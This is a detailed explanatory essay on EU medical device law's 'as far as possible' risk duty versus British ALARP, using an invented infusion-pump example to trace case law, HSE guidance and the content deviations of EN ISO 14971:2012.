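# "As far as possible" versus "as low as reasonably practicable" in EU medical device law and the AI Act

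## What do the two phrases ask of a manufacturer?

European Union law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of their products "as far as possible" (AFAP). British health and safety law requires employers and plant operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, the cost of a safety measure can count against it, which the plain wording of AFAP does not allow. In 2012 the European annexes to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, rejected ALARP for that reason. The difference now also matters outside device law, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was first drafted with the device wording but adopted with the phrase "in as far as technically feasible".

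Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. Each pump has a sensor that stops the flow when air gets into the line. Very occasionally the sensor misses a bubble, and a second sensor would catch it. The company expects to sell 10,000 pumps that each run for ten years, and its engineers estimate one death from a missed bubble in every ten million years of pump use. Over all the pumps that makes 0.01 expected deaths, or roughly a one in a hundred chance that anybody dies. The second sensor costs £40 per pump, so £400,000 in total. (The numbers are invented.)

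Under an ALARP duty, the company could justify leaving the sensor out by comparing its cost with its benefit. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible would seem to rule out that justification, because the sensor exists and works, and the wording of the duty does not mention price.

### Risk and residual risk

"Risk" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood that it will do so together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. Device law also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. For example, air in the line is a hazard, and one death from it in ten million years of use is a risk.

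Both phrases are rules about when a manufacturer may stop adding risk control measures. Risk control means choosing and carrying out measures that reduce a risk or hold it at a set level. For the pump, these might be a redesigned line, a second sensor, an alarm, or a warning in the instructions. The risk that remains afterwards, called residual risk, is rarely zero. HSE tells its staff that accidents will sometimes happen even where a risk is ALARP, and that only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely. The same is true of AFAP, since the second sensor can also fail.

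### *Edwards v National Coal Board*

ALARP takes its legal meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 decision of the English Court of Appeal. According to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, a large part of the side of an underground roadway fell on and killed a coal miner walking along it, and his widow sued the Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines. She relied on the Coal Mines Act 1911. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case note from a British legal-advice charity, sections 49 and 102(8) of that Act together placed an absolute duty on the mine owner to ensure that every roadway people travelled along had a secure roof and sides. An owner who broke the duty could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach.

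In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". It involves weighing the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if he shows a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. HSE quotes both judges in its principles for inspectors, where it calls *Edwards* the key case and concedes that the courts have otherwise given little guidance.

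The widow won. The Board failed to establish its defence because the risk far outweighed the sacrifice, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of workplace safety cases. The Board bore the burden of proof, and British regulators still place it on the company. The case does not establish how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

*Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, notes that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Parliament nevertheless used "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, and HSE applies the same tests to that phrase as to ALARP. The October 2025 edition of *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still bases the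 test on *Edwards* and later rulings.

### Gross disproportion

Under ALARP, HSE presumes that a company will adopt a measure unless the company shows that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents is worth, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE gives its staff two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

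HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the test into a ratio of costs to benefits. Rearranged, the duty requires a measure unless:

cost > disproportion factor × value of the risk removed

The value of the risk removed is the expected harm that the measure prevents, expressed in money. It equals the probability of the accident times the number of casualties times a standard sum per casualty. The disproportion factor is how many times that value the measure may cost before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. A factor of 1 would be break-even, and the factors for ALARP are higher.

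HSE works through the case of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using its 2003 values, which include £1,336,800 per death, HSE values eliminating the explosion at £9,283. The figure is small because the chance of an explosion over the full 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely even for consequences this grave, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000 (10 × £9,283).

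No court has supplied a factor like 10. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that it has no algorithm and that its inspectors judge case by case, using some rules of thumb from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. ONR attributes these to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is higher. ONR still cites these factors, but they are best treated as no more than customary because they come from one official at one inquiry some forty years ago.

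In the pump example, HSE's value for a death puts 0.01 expected deaths at £13,368. The second sensor, at £400,000, costs about thirty times as much. Applying a factor of 2, which suits a low risk to the public, raises the limit to £26,736, so the company need not fit the sensor. If the sensor cost £2 per pump, or £20,000 in all, ALARP would require it even though it would fail a break-even test.

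The company should still be careful about leaving out the £40 sensor. HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than the likely error is not a compelling reason to leave a measure out. If an inspector argued for a factor of 10, the limit would rise to about £134,000 and the sensor's cost would exceed it by a factor of just under three, which is within that error. The decision would then depend on how well the engineers know the one-in-ten-million figure.

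British regulators make most ALARP decisions without arithmetic, because HSE compares what the company does with "relevant good practice", meaning the controls it recognises as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. A company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. If HSE recognised a second sensor as good practice for pumps, the calculation above would not justify leaving it out. ONR adds that "good" here means good enough, and that the very best practice goes beyond what the law requires.

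Under ALARP, both regulators also ignore whether a particular company can afford a measure. If several options pass the test, HSE expects the company to choose the one with the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper. ALARP is therefore stricter than the word "reasonably" may suggest. But it still allows a company to reject a measure because of its price, which conflicts with "as far as possible".

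(As of June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, and describing the old versions as historical. ONR's later guide keeps the same test.)

### The three regions of tolerability

British regulators combine the ALARP duty with a second idea, the tolerability of risk. HSE first published its tolerability framework in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and says it still relies on the framework and has not changed its principles. In the revised edition of 1992, HSE reported that regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial risks in the UK. It set out a general version in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001.

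The framework sorts risks into three regions. The top region contains unacceptable risks, which ONR describes as too high even for people used to dangerous work such as mining or offshore fishing. The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, comparable to those most people run when they cross a road or take a train. Many diagrams label the region between them "ALARP". Society tolerates a risk in this region for the benefits that come with it, but only when the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains for major chemical sites.

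That label is misleading, because ONR says the legal duty covers every risk, not only those in the middle, and is separate from the question of tolerability. A site operator may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk, or may be in breach despite a broadly acceptable risk because some cheap improvement is still to be made. ONR will not usually press for further improvements at the bottom of the diagram, but the operator's obligation stays the same there.

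The pump's air bubble risk would probably count as broadly acceptable. A manufacturer that relied only on the diagram might therefore conclude that it could ignore the second sensor without any calculation, even at £2 a pump. British law does not allow this, and "as far as possible" is a stricter standard.

### Three kinds of duty

ALARP is a *cost-balanced duty*, under which the manufacturer weighs the expense of a measure against the risk it removes. A break-even rule would be a weaker duty of the same kind. "As far as possible", taken literally, is a *cost-blind duty*, under which expense is no excuse for leaving a measure out. Technical possibility still limits this duty, since nobody can fit a sensor that does not exist.

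A *benefit-qualified duty* requires the manufacturer to reduce risk as far as possible, except by measures that worsen the balance between the product's benefits and its risks. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) now explains its own "as far as possible" in roughly these terms. Suppose the second sensor drains the battery so fast that patients can no longer use the pump at home. If that lost benefit is greater than the risk removed, a benefit-qualified duty lets the manufacturer leave the sensor out. If the only objection to the sensor is its £400,000 cost, the manufacturer has to fit it, as it would under a cost-blind duty.

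These categories describe the wording of a rule, but courts may soften a strict rule when they apply it. The British government stressed this when the European Commission challenged the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act. In a notice about the dispute, HSE contrasted British law, where the text itself is flexible, with the law of some other member states, where the text is absolute and the courts consider proportionality when they apply it. If that is right, courts can take cost into account even when the text of a duty leaves no room for it, so the wording of "as far as possible" cannot by itself settle whether cost is excluded.

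### How EU product law fits together

ALARP grew out of a court case about a mine. A manufacturer selling in the EU meets its duty to reduce risk under a different system, in which legislation and technical standards have separate roles.

The legislation states what a product must achieve but mostly leaves open how to achieve it. An annex to each law lists binding safety objectives, called "essential requirements" in the Medical Devices Directive of 1993 (MDD) and "general safety and performance requirements" in the MDR, which replaced it. The annexes do not specify, for example, how many air sensors the pump maker must fit. The phrase "as far as possible" appears in these annexes.

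Standards fill in the detail of the legal requirements. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, for most devices CEN and CENELEC, to write or adopt a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it cites the standard in the Official Journal of the EU, which makes it a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who proves conformity another way has to make the whole argument itself, and few companies would choose to do so without a strong reason.

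For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body checks the manufacturer's work before the product goes on sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products. It examines the manufacturer's technical documents and quality system, including the file in which the pump maker explains why it did or did not fit a second sensor. Without the notified body's certificate, the manufacturer cannot lawfully put the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, on the pump.

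A standard can conflict with the law it supports because different people write the two for different purposes. An international committee writes ISO 14971 for manufacturers who sell under many legal systems. The European bodies adopt its text unchanged and add an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of EU law. If the standard lets a manufacturer stop reducing a risk where the law requires further reduction, the law prevails, and following the standard gives no presumption of conformity on that point. The annex is the place to warn of such a conflict, by listing it as a "content deviation", which is a point where the standard departs, or may be read as departing, from the legislation.

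The pump maker could adopt ALARP as its criterion, do the calculations correctly, leave out the £40 sensor and comply with every clause of the international standard. Its notified body could still refuse the certificate, because the annex to the law requires risks to be reduced "as far as possible".

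## Where did "as far as possible" in device law come from?

The phrase "as far as possible" entered European device law in 1990, in a directive on active implants such as pacemakers, which applied it only to certain risks. In 1993 the MDD made it part of a general duty for most medical devices. A 1998 directive on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) repeated that duty. The wording probably came from the Machinery Directive of 1989. The Commission commented on the essential requirements in its 1991 proposal for the MDD but did not explain the phrase, and no explanation from anyone else has been found.

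### The New Approach

In the 1980s each member state had its own rules for medical devices, and the differences obstructed trade. The Commission described the problem in a memorandum to its 1991 proposal, which appears in German in *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1992), a report by the German parliament's health committee. Many countries tested products before sale, while others relied on manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice. Several regulated sterile or single-use products as medicines. Between 1988 and 1990 the Commission received about 25 drafts of further national rules.

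The Council, where member states' ministers adopt laws, had already agreed on a method for replacing such rules. Its resolution of 7 May 1985, known as the New Approach, separated essential requirements, which replace the national rules, from voluntary standards. RAPS's *Medical Devices*, a history from a professional society for regulatory specialists, treats this separation as an essential feature of the method.

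The New Approach helps explain why the directives use such open wording. The MDD had to cover wound dressings, catheters, artificial joints, ventilators and radiotherapy machines, and no single numerical limit on risk could have suited them all. But the New Approach does not explain why the drafters chose "as far as possible" over "as low as reasonably practicable", which would have been just as open.

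### Active implants

The first device law under the New Approach was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 20 June 1990 on the approximation of the laws* (1990), which covered implants with their own power source. Section 8 of its Annex 1 required manufacturers to "remove or minimize as far as possible" risks including physical injury, leakage currents, overheating, interference from magnetic fields, and the ageing of materials in implants that nobody can maintain.

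The directive imposed no general duty to reduce every risk as far as possible. Under its general requirements, an implant could not compromise the patient's safety or present any risk to the people implanting it. Side effects had to be acceptable weighed against the intended performance. Designers also had to follow safety principles that took account of the state of the art, meaning the generally accepted level of technology and practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced.

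CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), the European edition of ISO 14971, nevertheless claims in an annex that sections 1 and 6 of the implants directive require manufacturers to reduce all risks "as far as possible". Neither section contains that phrase. The drafters may have inferred the duty from the ban on "any risk" to the people implanting the device, or carried it over from the MDD. The implants directive supports the duty only for particular risks, such as those in section 8.

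### The general duty in the MDD

The general duty first appeared in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993), which is the MDD. Three sections of its Annex I set out what a manufacturer had to do about risk in general:

- **Section 1** required devices not to compromise the safety of patients, users or other people. Any risks had to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety.
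- **Section 2** required manufacturers to follow safety principles, taking account of the state of the art, and to choose solutions in a fixed order. They had to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible (inherently safe design and construction)". Where appropriate, they then had to take adequate protection measures, including alarms if necessary, against risks they could not eliminate. Finally, they had to inform users of the residual risks.
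- **Section 6** required any undesirable side-effect to be an acceptable risk when weighed against the intended performance.

A device could satisfy section 1 and still fail section 2. For example, an infusion pump that helps thousands of patients and very rarely causes a death has benefits that easily outweigh its risks. But if the manufacturer could have designed a safer pump, it has not reduced the risks as far as possible.

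In section 2, "as far as possible" applies to design and construction, whereas protection measures need only be "adequate". A line that air could not enter would be inherently safe design, but a sensor that stops the flow when air appears looks more like a protection measure. The pump maker could therefore argue that one sensor was adequate and that the general duty did not require a second.

However, the pump maker would also have had to comply with section 12.1, on devices with programmable electronics, which required appropriate means to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a single fault in the system. A second sensor would be an obvious way to meet that requirement, since it could detect a bubble that the first sensor missed because it had broken. In 2012, CEN's drafters went further and read the MDD as requiring manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible,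 whatever the type of measure.

### "As far as possible", "minimize" and "practicable"

The Council of the European Communities repeated "as far as possible" in the MDD's specific requirements on infection, exposure to intended and stray radiation, electric shock, and the accidental release of dangerous levels of energy. Manufacturers had to "remove or minimize as far as is possible" the risks of injury from a device's physical features and of interference from its surroundings. Other requirements, including those on contaminants, fire, explosion and electromagnetic fields, used only "minimize". A requirement on substances entering the device used "as much as possible".

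The word "practicable" also appears in the MDD's Annex I. Devices that emit potentially hazardous radiation had to have visual displays or audible warnings "where practicable". Manufacturers had to identify devices and their detachable components "wherever reasonable and practicable", so that people could trace a potential risk. These clauses are weak evidence of what the drafters meant by "as far as possible" in section 2. They could suggest that the drafters deliberately kept the softer wording out of the general duty, but they concern whether to fit a particular feature or put identification on a part, not how far the manufacturer must reduce risk.

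The in vitro diagnostics directive weakens the argument further. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/79/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998) repeated section 2 of the MDD almost word for word, leaving out the mention of alarms. Its specific requirements differ more from those of the MDD:

| Subject of the requirement | MDD (1993) | In vitro diagnostics directive (1998) |
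|---|---|---|
| Contaminants and residues | "minimize" | "reduce as far as possible" |
| Fire and explosion | "minimize" | "reduce as far as possible" |
| Noise | "reduce to the lowest possible level" | "reduce as far as possible" |
| Vibration | "reduce to the lowest possible level" | "reduce to the lowest possible level" |
| Exposure to emitted radiation | "reduced as far as possible" | "minimised" |
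| Warnings of hazardous radiation | "where practicable" | "as far as possible" |

The recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons, do not explain these changes. "Minimize" became "reduce as far as possible" for fire, while the reverse happened for radiation. In 1998 the requirements on noise and vibration were almost identical apart from this wording, and it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted a different standard for each. The drafters probably treated the expressions as interchangeable. They also replaced "where practicable" with "as far as possible" for radiation warnings, which suggests that they did not distinguish carefully between those two either.

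The MDD's recitals support the same conclusion. One recital gives a single rule for interpreting any reference to "minimizing" or "reducing" risk, and the rule mentions economic considerations.

### The search for an explanation

The Commission presented its proposal for the MDD in August 1991. In the memorandum, it wrote that the proposal took over the level of harmonisation achieved by the implants directive and extended it to other devices. Article 3 of the proposal makes the essential requirements binding. The Commission commented on Articles 2 and 3 in a single sentence, calling them conventional New Approach provisions, and apparently saw no need to defend them.

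The three steps in section 2 probably come from the Machinery Directive of 1989. It already required machine makers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through inherently safe design, then to take protection measures, and then to inform users of the residual risks. The MDD has the same steps in the same order and nearly the same words. The implants directive cannot be the source, because it does not contain the steps.

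The two laws also covered related products. The Machinery Directive originally excluded medical machinery only if it was "used in direct contact with patients", and the 1998 directive replaced that exclusion with one for medical devices in general. Drafters therefore had a practical reason to keep the two sets of requirements similar. This evidence is circumstantial, and no drafter is on record as having copied the text. It is also unclear whether the three steps were already in the Commission's 1991 draft or were added during the negotiations. If the drafters did copy them, they may never have debated what "as far as possible" should mean for a medical device.

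During the negotiations, the European Parliament found the general tenor of the MDD proposal satisfactory but adopted amendments, according to its legislative summary *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (1994). The Bundestag's health committee came closer to the question of how far manufacturers should reduce risk. In October 1992 it asked the German government to press for several changes, including adopting the "minimisation principle" of German radiation protection law, which requires operators to keep exposure as low as possible even when it is already below the legal limit.

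This request takes up one sentence of the committee's recommendation, which leaves unclear whether the principle should apply to all devices or only to those that emit radiation. The final MDD requires manufacturers to reduce radiation exposure as far as possible without compromising the device's purpose. That requirement could reflect the German request, but the drafters could also have drawn on the implants directive, which had used similar wording two years earlier.

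The legislators could have chosen "reasonably practicable", since Britain was a member state and its 1974 Act already used the phrase. There is no known record of British ministers proposing it for medical devices, or of anyone rejecting it, though the Council's working papers may contain one. Until somebody finds such a record, arguments about what the legislators intended have to rest on the text and its recitals.

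### The 2007 amendment

In 2005 the Commission proposed to amend the MDD and the implants directive. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2005)681* (2005) explains that, although experience with the MDD had been extremely positive overall, some of it showed a need for better implementation. The proposal led to Directive 2007/47/EC.

Editorial marks in the British government's online copy of *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) indicate that the amendment replaced section 1 of the MDD's Annex I. The new section still required that risks be weighed against benefits. It also added a duty to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use error arising from a device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people use it. For the infusion pump, that would include the risk of a nurse entering ten times the intended dose because the keypad makes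 the mistake easy.

The amendment did not change the three steps in section 2. For active implants, it added a clinical evaluation and required manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art, taking into account the principles of risk management, but it did not add a general duty to reduce risk as far as possible.

The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), written by a group of notified bodies and industry associations, states that the directives' wording on risk management had not changed over time. That is true of section 2, but in section 1 the legislators had extended "as far as possible" to a new kind of risk, apparently without defining or limiting the phrase.

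### The first risk management standards

The MDD was adopted in 1993, before the first European standard on risk management for devices, EN 1441, which the notified bodies' group dates to 1994. The MDD did not define "risk", and the group observes that the word can mean a risk, a hazard or a hazardous situation in the directives, depending on the context.

EN 1441 covered only risk analysis, according to *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a history by van Vroonhoven, convener of the international working group on that standard. EN 1441 gave manufacturers a procedure for identifying hazards and estimating risks, so they could show conformity with the directives. The directives offered little guidance on which residual risks were acceptable.

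In 1998 the international working group turned EN 1441 into ISO 14971-1 with minimal editing. It planned further parts but then decided on a single document for the whole process, including risk control and monitoring after sale. This became the first edition of ISO 14971, published in 2000. The general duty in the MDD was already seven years old, so the directive's drafters cannot have chosen "as far as possible" to contradict the standard. The second edition, published in 2007, discussed ALARP in its Annex D. The Commission objected to the European version three years later.

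## Why did the European Commission object to ALARP in the device standard?

In the Commission's reading, the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 let manufacturers stop reducing a risk earlier than the directives allowed. Manufacturers could decide which risks were acceptable, disregard negligible risks, and take cost into account when reducing the rest. The European version was a harmonised standard, so following it gave manufacturers a presumption of conformity with the directives. The Commission formally objected in November 2010. In 2012 CEN issued a new European edition, which kept the international text but added annexes listing seven content deviations from the directives. Under one of them, manufacturers could not use ALARP to weigh costs.

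### Acceptable risk in the 2007 edition

ISO 14971:2007, which CEN adopted for Europe without changes, describes a process and does not set a level of safety. A manufacturer's top management writes a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. For each device, staff turn that policy into criteria, such as a grid of probability of harm against severity with the acceptable cells marked. They then estimate the risk of each hazardous situation and compare it with the criteria. If the criteria do not require the risk to be reduced, the manufacturer can skip most clauses on risk control for that situation.

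If the risk needs reducing, the manufacturer uses "one or more" of three options, in order of priority: inherent safety by design, protective measures, and information for safety. It then compares the residual risk with the criteria. A risk that still fails them can be acceptable if further control is not "practicable" and the evidence shows that the medical benefits outweigh the risk.

The international committee said it did not specify an acceptable level of risk because medical devices vary too much for a universal level to be meaningful, and because local laws, customs and values are a better guide to what each society will accept. It did require the manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk to follow the applicable national or regional regulations, and to take account of the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. The standard permitted a criterion based on cost but did not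 require one. A company selling in the EU could therefore have written "as far as possible" into its own criteria.

### ALARP in Annex D.8

ALARP appears mainly in Annex D.8, which is informative, so it offers guidance but no requirements. The committee suggested there that a manufacturer "might find it convenient" to use the approach. After the manufacturer applies a risk control option, the residual risk falls into one of three regions. It exceeds the manufacturer's limit, is negligible because it is comparable with everyday risks, or lies between the two. A risk in the middle region is acceptable once the manufacturer has chosen the option that reduces it to the lowest practicable level, considering the benefits of accepting the risk and the costs of reducing it further.

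Annex D.8 divides practicability into two parts:

- **Technical practicability** is the ability to reduce the risk regardless of cost. It is doubtful when, for example, a device would carry so many warning labels that they hamper the user, or so many alarms that they cause confusion. Another example is turning the power of an electrosurgical unit down below the level at which it works.
- **Economic practicability** is the ability to reduce the risk without making the device "an unsound economic proposition". The example of a doubtful case is duplicating every critical component in a defibrillator.

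The committee qualified the economic part by saying that manufacturers should not use it to justify "unnecessary risk", and should normally reduce risks that are close to their limit even at considerable cost. Cost and availability count only to the extent that they affect human health. But Annex D.8 contains no test for when a risk is unnecessary.

This version of ALARP differs from the British one. The test in Annex D.8 is whether the device would remain economically sound, and the annex does not mention gross disproportion. A very profitable pump might therefore need the £40 sensor when one with a thin margin might not, a distinction that British regulators do not allow. Annex D.8 also lets manufacturers leave out negligible risks, which British law does not.

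### The formal objection

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, reviews its standards regularly. According to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, a broad majority voted to confirm the 2007 edition in a review that closed in October 2010. The following month the Commission formally objected to the European version, then EN ISO 14971:2009, and to several other harmonised standards. (BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012 Medical devices* (2012), a product page from the British standards body, dates the Commission's concern to 2011, when the dispute was already under way.)

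A formal objection is a safeguard for cases where products that follow a harmonised standard might still fall short of the essential requirements. *The Operation of Directive 98/34/EC in 2009 and 2010* (European Commission, 2011) explains that a member state or the Commission can raise one. The Commission then consults a committee of national representatives and decides whether the presumption of conformity should stand. It decided seven objections in those two years, keeping the presumption in three cases and restricting or withdrawing it in four. The procedure was slow. The annexes to that report (European Commission, 2011) list cases that took between sixteen months and four years, on products such as fire extinguishers, hearing protectors and toys.

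None of the seven decisions concerned ISO 14971, which is unsurprising because the Commission objected to the standard only at the end of 2010. No later decision on it is known, and CEN's revision may have made one unnecessary.

The objection does not appear to be public, so the Commission's reasons are known only from the annexes that followed and from other people's accounts. RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards*, a trade press report, said the Commission objected to 11 standards. The Commission wanted either the standards bodies to change them or companies to stop referring to them in their technical documentation.

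Because the objection covered so many standards, the Commission's concern was probably broader than ALARP. FDAnews' *EC’s Objections to Device Standards Could Signal Industry Globalization* (2011) suggested that the system might simply be becoming more international and less focused on European requirements, and that the standards might not be full of problems. CEN similarly wrote later, in the new annexes, that matching the European requirements exactly is not the primary goal of an international standard for worldwide use. On ALARP in particular, the notified bodies' group understood the Commission to be worried that economic considerations might override safety.

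The international committee responsible for ISO 14971 defended the standard and asked the Commission to use less damaging tools in future, according to RAJ Devices' *Key standards committee takes on European Commission objections to EN/ISO 14971*. In *How Far is "Possible" for Risk Management?*, published in the device industry magazine BONEZONE, the consultant Robert Packard and the lawyer Erik Vollebregt report that the Commission rejected every argument about economic considerations from manufacturers, the committee and notified bodies. Both disagree with the Commission and do not record its replies.

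### EN ISO 14971:2012

CEN approved the new European edition on 16 May 2012 and published it that July. According to its endorsement notice, CEN took over the text of ISO 14971:2007 without modification. The changes are in the foreword and in three annexes, which compare the standard with the MDD (Annex ZA), the active implants directive (Annex ZB) and the in vitro diagnostics directive (Annex ZC). CEN's 2007 edition already had an Annex ZA.

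The numbering has caused confusion. EN ISO 14971:2012 is the 2012 European adoption of ISO's 2007 standard, and there is no "ISO 14971:2012". ISO did not withdraw ALARP or change its own text. The European edition therefore contains both Annex D.8, which recommends ALARP as a convenient approach, and Annex ZA, under which manufacturers must not use it to weigh costs. The European annexes concern only devices for the EU market. Elsewhere the 2007 edition continued to apply on its own, and Packard and Vollebregt note that the American and Canadian regulators both recognised it.

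### The seven content deviations

For each content deviation, CEN gives the position under the standard, the position under the directive, and the consequence. The table summarises the entries for the MDD, and its third column gives CEN's reading of the directive.

| Content deviation | Under ISO 14971:2007 | Under the MDD, as CEN reads it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible risks | Manufacturers may discard them. | Manufacturers must reduce every risk as much as possible, whatever its size, and weigh all risks against the device's benefit. | Manufacturers must take all risks into account. |
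| 2. Acceptability of risks | Manufacturers seem free to set the threshold, and only unacceptable risks need to enter the overall risk-benefit analysis. | Manufacturers must reduce all risks as far as possible and weigh them together against the benefit, "acceptable" or not. | Manufacturers may not apply acceptability criteria before applying sections 1 and 2 of the MDD's Annex I. |
| 3. ALARP | Annex D.8 contains the ALARP concept, which has an economic element. | Section 2 and various particular requirements demand reduction "as far as possible", with no room for economic considerations. | Manufacturers and notified bodies may not apply ALARP "with regard to economic considerations". |
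| 4. Risk-benefit analysis | Manufacturers seem to need one only for risks that fail their own criteria. | Section 1 requires an overall analysis in every case, and section 6 requires manufacturers to weigh side-effects against performance. | Manufacturers must always weigh both the individual risk and all risks combined against the benefit. |
| 5. Risk control options | Manufacturers use "one or more" of the three options and may stop once the risk is acceptable. | Section 2 requires manufacturers to apply the options cumulatively. | Manufacturers must apply all the options, except any that would not improve safety. |
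| 6. Inherently safe design | "Inherent safety by design" is the first option, but the clause does not define it. | Section 2 is more precise: manufacturers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through inherently safe design and construction. | Manufacturers must apply the directive's wording and cannot rely on the standard alone. |
| 7. Information for users | Information for safety is a risk control option, so it can lower the residual risk. | Users receive information about the residual risks, which implies that the information does not lower them. | Manufacturers may not claim any further risk reduction from information. |

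Annex ZC repeats all seven deviations for in vitro diagnostics, but Annex ZB lists only the first four for active implants. Annex ZB probably omits deviations 5, 6 and 7 because they depend on the three steps in section 2 of the MDD (safe design, then protection, then information), which the implants directive lacks.

### What deviation 3 rules out

The central claim of the four-sentence entry on ALARP is that the directive requires risk reduction "as far as possible" without "room for economic considerations". The part about economic considerations is CEN's interpretation. Packard and Vollebregt point out that the essential requirements never mention them, and CEN in effect treats this omission as an exclusion. A recital to the MDD does mention economic considerations, and critics of deviation 3 rely on it.

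Manufacturers may not apply ALARP "with regard to economic considerations", but they can apparently still consider technical practicability. Annex D.8 had already mentioned that some fields, such as radiation protection, use an "as low as reasonably achievable" approach, which it explains as considering technical achievability and ignoring economic practicability. Deviation 3 in effect makes that the rule for every device sold in the EU.

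Under deviation 3, the pump maker can no longer use the second sensor's £400,000 cost as a reason to leave it out, however small the risk. It could still object that the sensor would cause so many false alarms that nurses would start to ignore them, since Annex D.8 lists confusing alarms as an example of doubtful technical practicability. It could also argue that the sensor would compromise the pump's intended use by draining the battery and making the pump useless at home. So although deviation 3 describes a cost-blind duty, a manufacturer who kept Annex D.8's account of technical practicability would apply something close to a benefit-qualified duty.

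Deviation 3 leaves open how to treat a safety measure that makes a device so expensive that some patients go without it. Annex D.8 had recognised this possibility by connecting cost with the availability of treatment. If the second sensor raised the pump's price so much that small hospitals stopped buying it, the company could describe this either as an economic consideration, which deviation 3 excludes, or as a loss of medical benefit. CEN does not distinguish the manufacturer's costs from patients' access to the device.

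### How the other deviations support deviation 3

Without the other deviations, manufacturers could easily avoid deviation 3. The pump maker could set its threshold for acceptable risk at one death per million years of pump use. The air bubble risk, at one death per ten million years, would fall below that threshold, and the company would never have to discuss the price of a second sensor, even if the price was why it chose the threshold. Deviation 2 prevents this by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible before they apply any criteria of their own. Deviation 1 prevents a company from avoiding the discussion by calling the risk negligible.

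Deviation 5 prevents a manufacturer from stopping after the first successful measure. If the pump maker redesigned the line so that air rarely entered it, the risk might meet the company's criteria without any sensor. Under the standard the company could stop there, but under deviation 5 it must also add a protective measure and inform users, unless the addition would not improve safety. Deviation 5 does not require the second sensor, however, because it concerns types of measure and a single sensor is already a protective measure. The case for the second sensor therefore rests on the duty to reduce every risk as far as possible, which CEN states in deviations 1 and 2.

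Deviation 7 also matters for cost because information is usually the cheapest measure. The pump maker could spend almost nothing to print an instruction telling nurses to check the line for bubbles, then claim that the instruction had lowered the risk enough to make a second sensor unnecessary. Deviation 7 rules out that claim. However, it seems to conflict with deviation 5, which treats information as one of the options that manufacturers must apply unless it would not improve safety. If information never reduces risk, that exception would seem to apply to information in every case. The conflict has little practical effect because the MDD separately requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks.

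The remaining two deviations have less to do with cost. Under Deviation 4, the pump maker must weigh the pump's risks against its benefits even if every risk meets the company's criteria. Deviation 6 is the weakest of the seven. The clause at issue does not define inherent safety by design, but Annex D.5 of the same standard explains the term as eliminating a hazard or reducing the probability or severity of the harm. The MDD's wording adds little beyond "construction".

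Taken together, the seven deviations seem to let a manufacturer leave out a measure only if it is not technically practicable or would not make the device safer.

### The legal weight of an informative annex

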